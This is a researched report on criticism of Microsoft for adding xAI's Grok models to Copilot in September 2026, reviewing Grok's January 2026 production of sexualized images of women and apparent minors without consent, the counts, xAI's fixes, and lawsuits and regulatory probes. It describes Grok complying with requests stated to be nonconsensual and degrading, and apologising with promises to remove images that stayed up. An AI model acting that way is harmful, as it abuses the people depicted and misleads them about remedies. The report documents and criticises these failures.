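# Criticism of Microsoft for adding Grok to Copilot after Grok's nonconsensual sexual images

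## What Microsoft added to Copilot

On 12 September 2026, Microsoft began offering Grok, a family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI, in Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the paid AI assistant in Microsoft's work software. The decision drew objections because in January 2026 users had prompted Grok to undress or sexualize women and minors in photographs without their consent. News reports mentioned the two events together, but few named critics addressed Microsoft itself, and most of the anger was directed at xAI.

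### The release of 12 September

Microsoft announced the addition of Grok on a Saturday in a blog post titled "Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed Grok on X with the words "More model choice". Musk wrote that his spreadsheets and presentations would now be "10 times better", Mullick reported in *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

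Microsoft released Grok in Copilot as a limited preview. Quintet (2026), in *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, reported that it was open only to eligible customers in Microsoft's Frontier program, and not to those in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association or the United Kingdom. Customers who opt in to Frontier get AI features before general availability, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Frontier*. Features move from early access to broader testing before becoming "fully released and supported", according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now offers model choice and browser use (Frontier)*, so a preview like Grok's is near the start of that process.

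*Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026), a post on a blog about Microsoft's public-sector business, lists the conditions for using Grok besides Frontier membership. Users needed a Microsoft 365 Copilot license, and an administrator in their organization had to switch Grok on, because the setting is off by default. Microsoft also lets people with ordinary Personal and Family subscriptions into Frontier, but on Shintaku's account those without the Copilot license would still not see Grok. In September, only a small part of the applications' users could have opened Grok in them, although Mullick was right that businesses, students and professionals use these applications every day.

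If an administrator has turned the setting on, a menu in the three applications offers four options: Auto, GPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Grok. On Auto, Copilot picks the model it rates best for the task, according to Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*, while the other options let the user choose. An employee who leaves the menu on Auto may therefore presumably get Grok's work without choosing it. In late April 2026, Microsoft was due to start letting administrators assign an outside provider, such as Anthropic or xAI, to specific users or groups instead of to everyone.

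The first reports refer to "Grok models" without a version number. Musk had postponed the launch of Grok 4.7 the day before, as Quintet noted, so Copilot presumably started with an older model.

Microsoft said that whether it expands Grok in Copilot would depend on customer feedback, usage, and how well the models fit the product, according to Quintet and The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026). The possible expansion includes the general Copilot Chat, which is not part of the preview. Windows Central expected general support to follow, and Shintaku wrote of an intent to expand more broadly, while Quintet described the expansion as undecided, which is closer to the conditions Microsoft announced.

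Nothing on that list concerns Grok's conduct outside Copilot. Microsoft said that models go through testing, safety validation and Responsible AI reviews before customers get them. In a Responsible AI review, Microsoft checks a model or product against its own safety and ethics rules.

The criticism is about Microsoft adding Grok to Copilot in September 2026. That release is easy to confuse with xAI's own Grok plug-in for Excel, which came out in July and which Hale covered in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason* (2026).

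### Models, products and names

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a model and a product. A model is the trained system that takes in a request and produces an output. A product is what a company builds around a model, including the window people type into, the filters, the rules about who may use it, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The same model can behave differently in two products. Windows Central wrote that readers should not expect Grok's irreverent tone in their spreadsheets because in Copilot the model works under Microsoft's system prompts and guardrails.

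xAI blurs this distinction by using the name Grok for both its family of models and its chatbot, which is available on X and in its own app. Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, is separate from the Grok models that write text.

Two terms describe the images in the scandal. *Nonconsensual intimate imagery* means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including images made with AI. *Child sexual abuse material* means sexual imagery of minors, including AI-made imagery where the law covers it. The second definition doesn't mention consent because a minor cannot give it.

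Grok's maker has appeared under several names. Microsoft called it xAI in its notices of February 2026. By July, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had an AI unit named SpaceXAI, as Peers reported in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. Microsoft used SpaceXAI in its September announcement, but Windows Central used xAI in its report of the same release. By October, Grok's maker used SpaceXSI on its own site. This report uses xAI from here on.

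### Grok in Microsoft products since 2025

Microsoft had been selling access to Grok for well over a year by then. It first offered Grok through its cloud, announcing at its Build conference on 19 May 2025 that it would include Grok in a catalog of 1,900 models that Microsoft or its partners run, as Axios reported in *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (2025). Most of the service's customers are developers, who build their own software on the models. The service was called Azure AI Foundry at the time and is now Microsoft Foundry.

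Grok 4 reached the same service in September 2025 (Moyér, 2025, *The Tech Radar*). *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* described that August how Microsoft had first limited it to a preview for a handful of customers. The Polish technology site CentrumXP was impressed with the result, and wrote under one heading in *Sztuczna inteligencja Elona Muska Grok 4 dostepny w Azure AI Foundry* that Microsoft had taught Grok responsibility and Musk had not managed to. This is an early form of the argument that the product around a model can make up for the model's reputation.

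Grok was also available early on in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that is separate from the Copilot in Word.

| Date | Release | Relative to the January 2026 scandal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Grok on Azure AI Foundry | Before |
| August 2025 | Grok in GitHub Copilot | Before |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 on Azure AI Foundry | Before |
| 19 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio | After |
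| 2026, ahead of Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.3 on Microsoft Foundry | After |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 in GitHub Copilot | After |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | After |
| 12 September 2026 | Grok models in Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint | After |

Five of the eight releases came after the scandal. Microsoft had decided to keep working with xAI by February at the latest, within weeks of the images. Anyone who objects to the September release only because of the images has the same reason to object to the four earlier releases that followed the scandal. An objection specific to September has to be about the audience, which did change. Foundry, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio are for people who build things with AI, whereas Word, Excel and PowerPoint are for more or less everyone in an office.

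### From xAI's contract to Microsoft's

The terms also changed between February and September, and the change makes Microsoft more answerable for xAI.

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In February it gained Grok 4.1 Fast, a version of Grok that generated only text. Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* expressly ruled out images and other media. Only people building agents in the United States could use the model, and only after an administrator had opted in. xAI ran it outside Microsoft's environments, and customers who used it entered a relationship with xAI "independent of Microsoft", under xAI's enterprise terms and data protection addendum. Microsoft assured customers that xAI would not keep their data or use it to train its models.

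Administrators got a blunter version. According to Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026), data that customers used with Grok left Microsoft's compliance and audit boundaries. Three sets of promises that Microsoft normally makes did not apply:

- its Product Terms, the general contract for its services
- its Data Protection Addendum, which governs how it handles customers' data
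- its commitments about where in the world that data stays

Shintaku later summed up these terms as "use at your own risk".

In September xAI became a subprocessor instead. A subprocessor is an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf, under Microsoft's contract with the customer. The term comes from European data protection law, under which the customer decides what happens to the data. Microsoft (2025) defines customer data as everything a customer provides through the service, including text, sound, video and image files, and forbids subprocessors to use it for anything except the work Microsoft has hired them to do.

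The Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum do apply to Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as Shintaku pointed out in contrasting the new release with the old one. Before a company becomes a subprocessor, it must pass an assessment under Microsoft's supplier program, meet the program's security, compliance and privacy requirements, and accept contractual oversight. Microsoft says it continues to check subprocessors afterwards. In June 2026, its documentation listed Anthropic as a subprocessor but still put xAI and the French developer Mistral among the providers whose models customers "connect to". xAI seems to have become a subprocessor over the summer.

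In February Microsoft could fairly present itself as a marketplace, where a customer who wanted Grok dealt with xAI and took the risk. By September xAI was Microsoft's own supplier, and Microsoft had vetted it and was responsible for how it handled data. That weakens the argument that xAI's behavior is xAI's business, but doesn't refute it, because the vetting Microsoft describes covers security, compliance and privacy. A supplier could meet all those requirements while its consumer chatbot was producing sexual images of strangers for the public.

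Subprocessor status also does not establish whose computers Grok runs on. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* explained to administrators that the new setting for OpenAI, which became a subprocessor in July 2026, covered models that OpenAI operates itself and not the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in Azure. By analogy, xAI probably runs Grok in Copilot, but the September reports do not confirm this.

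The other two suppliers' models were also off by default at first, and Microsoft later turned them on by default. Anthropic's models entered some Copilot experiences in September 2025 as an opt-in under Anthropic's own terms, much as Grok entered Copilot Studio. On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a subprocessor and Microsoft turned its models on by default for many customers. Microsoft's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* (2025) had announced the change a month earlier. Microsoft introduced the setting for OpenAI-operated models on 9 July 2026, with the models off, and turned them on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers whose administrators had not opted out.

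xAI has made the move from its own contract to Microsoft's without the move to "on". Perhaps Microsoft is being more careful with Grok than it was with Claude. Or perhaps this is just what a preview looks like, and the default will flip at general release as it did for the others. The setting by itself can't tell the two apart.

### Since September

Five days after the announcement, the rollout was still under way. *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) described a phased release that would start in the United States and said readers in Britain and the EU would have to wait a little longer.

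No news report from October to early December 2026 appears to record that Microsoft widened the preview, changed its terms or withdrew it. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, since Microsoft often makes such changes through notices to administrators, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the general press may not report them. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft put the three applications, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, inside Copilot, as Constantin reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026). That gives people a new place to open their documents but does not in itself give more of them access to Grok.

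## Grok's record of sexual images made without consent

The sexual images came from Grok's public account on X (formerly Twitter), which xAI owned. Users could tag the account in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. In late December 2025, X also added an "edit image" button. According to DW, people soon complained that users were removing some or all of the clothes from women and children in photographs.

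The trend seems to have started with adult-content creators who had Grok make sexualized pictures of themselves as advertising, according to *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a post by Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI images. Almost immediately, other users asked for similar pictures of women who had not consented. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

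xAI had had warnings. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok.com, its own website, for making adult content, full nudity included. X users then increasingly asked the chatbot to undress people, and the requests escalated through December, according to a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualizing children, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out on 2 January, so the company had at least thought of the worst case.

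X also had a poor record with nonconsensual sexual images before Grok could make them, one that goes back years according to 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit in which researchers reported some images to X as nonconsensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity.

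### Why posting in public mattered

A "nudify" app is a separate program or website that alters photographs to make people appear nude. A user has to find the app, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, make the image in private and post it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, argue that Grok on X reduced this to one step. The tool was already on the platform, the photograph usually was too, and making the image also published it.

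A woman could therefore find the altered picture directly under her own post, where her followers would see it too. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the AI Forensics report behind the policy brief, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those were to someone else's post. These percentages show how common it was to bring Grok into another person's thread, but they cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the mentions were image requests. The later policy brief describes all 50,000 as image requests, which looks like a mistake.

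Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) described threads in which one person's relatively mild request prompted others to make more extreme ones, which the company interpreted as both collaboration and competition. It also found that the targets included people with no public profile. On 3 January, one user had Grok sexualize women in workplace settings about 50 times, using webinar screenshots and office photographs. The user tagged one of the women in the posts, and she has since deleted her account.

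The few victims who spoke to reporters described similar trouble getting help. A 23-year-old student who gave her name as Maddie found on New Year's Day that two strangers had used Grok to remove her boyfriend from a photograph and undress her. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no answer, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, had written on X that she did not consent to alterations of her pictures. "Nothing works," she said, and she could not leave the site because her income depended on it. Some women argued with Grok directly. It often apologized and promised to remove the images, but in many cases they stayed up.

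Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that some of the images of her depicted her as a minor. She told Nolan (2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*) that after she complained publicly, X removed her verified status without telling her.

The scale was also new. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account. The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, The Star reported. The comparison is inexact because "sexually suggestive" is a looser category than undressing, and nobody can count the images that nudify apps make in private. But these differences would have to be enormous to account for the gap.

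### Counting the images

Copyleaks published the earliest and crudest estimate on 31 December. The company looked through the photo tab of Grok's account for sexualized alterations of images of seemingly real women, with no clear sign of consent, and found roughly one a minute. It did not say how long it had looked, and it advertised its own detector in the same post. Two days later, according to DW, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok change what people in photographs were wearing. That count does not show how many of the requests Grok fulfilled.

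Four larger counts followed, and AI models did most of the sorting in at least three of them:

- Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users, with no filter for content, and had one of Google's Gemini models describe each one. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.
- Oh analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over a single day.
- Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to the full 4.4 million.
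- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to 4.6 million images over 11 days. It classified the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced its table of results.

| Count | Dates of the images | What counted | Result |
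|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| Oh, in The Star | 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% of images; 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% of images; 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December to about 8 January | People in sexual positions, in revealing clothing, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% of images; 3.0 million in 11 days |

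Much of the spread comes from the categories in the third column. None of these categories is nudity. An ordinary swimsuit picture counts as minimal attire, and it also counts as sexualized under the Center's definition. That definition also includes poses and fluids, so it should give a higher share. The Times counted only women and intended its figure as a minimum. The dates also matter because Bouchaud's sample ended the day after Musk posted the bikini picture, when the surge had barely begun.

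Definitions can't explain why Oh has the highest share of the four but the lowest rate, though. Oh's rate is 6,700 sexualized images an hour, while the Times estimate works out at about 8,300 and the Center's at about 11,400. If the 85% applies to the same day as the hourly count, Oh saw around 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times total implies more than 20,000. Perhaps Grok posted fewer images that day, but more likely Oh's method caught only some of them. In that case 6,700 an hour is an undercount, and the 85% depends on which images the method caught.

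No count in the table measured consent. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that the Center's report did not give the number of images made without it. The Center counted photorealistic images, some of which may not show real people, and some users were asking for pictures of themselves. Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) refers to millions of nonconsensual images, which goes further than the data. That description may well be right. In a sample from February and March, Fontana and colleagues found that the user claimed to be the person pictured in only 57 of 1,526 cases, under 4%. But the sample covers a different period, after xAI had changed who could use the tool.

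Most reports repeat the Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of likely children. The Center found 101 such images in its sample of 20,000. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, which gives a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone would put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. Age is a larger source of uncertainty because the AI model had to estimate it from a synthetic picture. Red Hot Cyber reported that the Center separately counted about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

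Bouchaud's sample was the same size, and 2% of its images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Most of these young people were not in minimal attire, so the 2% is not a figure for sexual images of children, though people sometimes quote it as one. Bouchaud checked the subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. A few of the children in Grok's images looked younger than five. The Center counted 101 images, a difference that its later dates and wider definition could explain. Even Bouchaud's lower rate, applied to 4.4 million images, would mean more than 6,000 such images.

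The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection group, reported in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) that it had found images on a dark web forum, including topless pictures of girls, that users there said they had made with Grok. Only the users' claims connect the images to Grok.

### What xAI changed, and what tests found

The first apparent response was an apology on Grok's own account for sexualized images of two girls aged between 12 and 16, which AI Forensics dates to 28 December. A later post, which DW quoted, said "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot generated these posts, so they are poor evidence of what anyone at xAI had decided.

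X's safety team issued its first official statement on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. The team held users responsible, warned them of suspensions and possible legal consequences, and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). That day, Musk also wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Journalists who wrote to xAI got an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images.

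By then X had apparently begun to block some requests. In its 6 January review, Copyleaks saw signs of this but also saw sexualized images continue to appear.

xAI announced its first restriction on 9 January (8 January according to the Times), limiting image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that the change "simply turns" the making of unlawful images "into a premium service". Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that the change did not meaningfully limit the model itself. He also doubted that payment details would help to identify offenders, because people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The figures in AI Forensics partly support the critics. Verified users accounted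 for 22% of image generations before the change and virtually all of them after it, so the restriction shut out most of the people making images but left the rest with the same tool.

On the evening of 14 January, X's safety team said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to subscribers too. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement as saying that X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not name the jurisdictions. Gizmodo called the post confusing because different rules applied depending on whether someone tagged the Grok account or opened the Grok tab on X.

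In the clearest sign of improvement, AI Forensics reported that fewer than 10% of the images from Grok's account on 13 and 14 January showed people in minimal attire, down from about half around New Year. X published its new rules on the evening of the 14th, so nearly all of the fall must have come from something earlier, either the subscriber limit, less publicized changes to the filters, or the new measures themselves if X had switched them on before announcing them. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

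None of this applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. PBS reported that week that the standalone Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It suspected that some of the people shown were minors. The group called the material from Grok Imagine vastly more explicit than anything Grok's account had posted on X. It did not explain how it chose the conversations, so the finding shows what the tool could produce but not how most people used it.

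Reuters ran the most direct test of the new rules. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often stating that the person had not agreed. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters report, gives the results:

- Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of the 45 the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said outright that they would use the image to degrade someone.
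- On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, which could easily be chance in samples this small. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the other failed cases, it returned no reply, a generic error, or a picture of a different, apparently invented person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts and got none, so the test covers only the milder end of what people had complained about. They also gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined every time. xAI's competitors had evidently managed to prevent this, including OpenAI, whose models are listed alongside Grok in the Copilot menu.

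Engadget's later report, *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), concluded that the safeguards stopped obvious requests but were weak against others.

### From February to Microsoft's release

Fontana and colleagues began collecting data on 19 February 2026, the day Microsoft put Grok into Copilot Studio. Their measurement is the most careful, and the only large one from after the January restrictions. X had refused their request for access under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data from large platforms, so they sampled Grok's public replies through ten accounts of their own until 27 March. They gathered about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in some 51,000 of these, and the team could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

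An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to have made it. One member of the team reviewed them all, rejected more than four in ten, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations studied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. Only one person did the review, to spare the others the material, and the researchers acknowledge that another reviewer might have judged some cases differently. The January counts used models for simpler questions, but far fewer of the results were checked by hand, so they may contain some of the same error.

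This 3% can't be compared directly with the 65% of early January because the two figures measure different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked at images alone and counted any photorealistic person in revealing clothing, while the Delft team required an explicit request, a real person and a result that matched. The Delft researchers say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. Other evidence leaves little doubt that public sexualized images became much rarer after mid-January, but the Delft team still found cases throughout the five weeks. On one day, they made up slightly more than 6% of the images.

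Four in five of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Nearly a quarter seemed to be private individuals, although the AI model used to classify people's roles was right only about half the time. Fewer than half of the requests were to remove clothing or increase nudity. Most were for more revealing or sexualized clothes, so a filter that detects only nudity would miss many of them.

The study is also relevant to xAI's early position that users were at fault. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced a fifth of them. X had said in January that it would punish the people responsible. If it was doing so, it was slow to reach the most persistent ones, even though everyone using the feature at the time was supposed to be a paying subscriber whose details X had on file.

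In April, NBC News published findings on what was still online. X's safety team responded that it prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). They showed celebrities and one elected official, US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. xAI and X did not answer questions about the deepfakes, but they disappeared from the site shortly afterwards, and X took down posts that linked to them.

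The June finding shows that xAI was hosting the images, but not when users made them, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions were still failing to stop new ones. It is stronger evidence that xAI wasn't looking very hard for old ones, since the images showed famous women, were on the company's own website, and disappeared once a reporter asked about them.

In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The company was still treating the user as the wrongdoer, but had now taken him to court.

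No outside test of Grok's image tools seems to have appeared between then and 12 September. When Microsoft added Grok to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the latest public evidence about Grok.com was three months old, and the latest systematic evidence about X dated from March. xAI may have fixed the remaining problems over the summer, but nobody outside the company had shown that it did.

In late November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. Dupré reported that X replied with a long statement about protecting children, and that the statement's tone was much more serious than before.

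## Government action against xAI and the exclusion of Europe from the preview

When Microsoft added Grok to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, authorities in California, Britain and the European Union were investigating the images, and several groups of plaintiffs were suing xAI. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have found that xAI or X broke the law over the images.

### The American states

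Regulators abroad objected loudly in the first weeks, while Grok kept operating in the United States with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). California was the early exception, where Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.

Bonta told xAI to stop making or publishing sexually explicit images of minors or people who had not consented, and to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" anyone else who did so. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) gives the legal basis as civil law, criminal law on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, and the state's law on unfair business practices. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Bonta also relied on a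 deepfake pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier. xAI had five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

An attorney general can send such a letter without a court's approval, so it is an accusation, not a finding. Bonta's announcement called the material "potentially illegal" in one place and "illegal" in another. A month later, Bonta told Reuters that California was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, that xAI had deflected responsibility, and that paying subscribers could still make some sexualized content. The Standard carried the interview under the title *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. California does not seem to have announced any further action over Grok since then, so the investigation was presumably still open in September.

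On 23 January another 35 attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to xAI. North Carolina's Jeff Jackson led the group, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). They represented the District of Columbia, three territories and 31 states, including Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters.

The attorneys general wrote that Grok's images might violate state and federal law, and that the ability to make them looked like "a feature, not a bug". They accepted that xAI's recent restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted assurance that the restrictions worked and would last. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), they demanded that xAI explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing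 ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts.

Two of the signatories, Oregon and Virginia, sued in late November, filing the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virginia accuses the companies of misleading millions of Virginians about Grok's safeguards and seeks up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Consumer Protection Act, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). In September, Microsoft could have read the letter that preceded the lawsuits, but not these allegations.

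### The Take It Down Act

The main federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

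The removal duty binds "covered platforms", which are public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' posts, and sites that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. X plainly qualifies. Grok.com is a harder case because it is mainly a tool for generating content, even if it also hosted some of the results. Copilot in Word is neither kind of platform.

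Even X has to remove an image only after someone entitled to ask requests it, and it then has 48 hours to do so. The deepfakes that WIRED found on Grok.com in June, a few weeks after this duty took effect, don't establish a breach, even if Grok.com counts as a covered platform. The duty also doesn't require a company to stop its model from making such images.

### Britain, the European Union and the national blocks

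Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it. Platforms must prioritize certain categories, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator can fine a company that fails to comply £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

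On 3 February Ofcom said that its investigation covered X and not xAI, and that the law limited its power to look into illegal images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). This scope is narrower than news reports often suggested. Ofcom then announced an audit of X and of Grok on X for February and March, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026).

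On 14 October, a month after Microsoft's release, Ofcom narrowed the case further. It had found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proof of age, but only under specific conditions that had no direct connection to the Grok reports. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the duties on children's access to harmful content without making findings on them. The part of the case on illegal content, including the images, remained open. Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before it can decide that X broke the law, and it had not issued that notice by its October update.

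Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation too, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* noted.

On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own case against X under the EU's Digital Services Act. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Articles 34 and 35 of the Act contain these duties, according to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026). The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before, but that fine was unrelated to Grok's images. It concerned X's advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and interface design, according to The Paypers' *European Commission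 probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

X may have trouble defending its risk assessments. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of the three annual reports X has filed on the risks of its service mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. She also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is a researcher's argument, and the Commission had still not decided its own case against X on 3 December.

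Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines took the most drastic action, blocking Grok in January as an emergency measure, without a trial. All three had restored access by early February after assurances from the company, and no block was in force when Microsoft released its preview.

### The private lawsuits

Plaintiffs filed the first class action in a federal court in Northern California on 23 January. They allege that xAI knew the danger to women and girls, failed to build in safeguards, and chose to profit from the demand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

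In July, two more plaintiffs joined a class action that three women had brought against xAI. One is a minor who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). The alleged abuse is much worse than the bikini pictures on X. The suit also names Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant.

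By late August, a proposed class action also alleged that xAI feeds Grok's abusive images back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. This is the only claim here that would tie the images to how xAI trains its AI, and not just to the filters around it. Nobody has proved it, and it would take further evidence to show that such training affected the models that write text.

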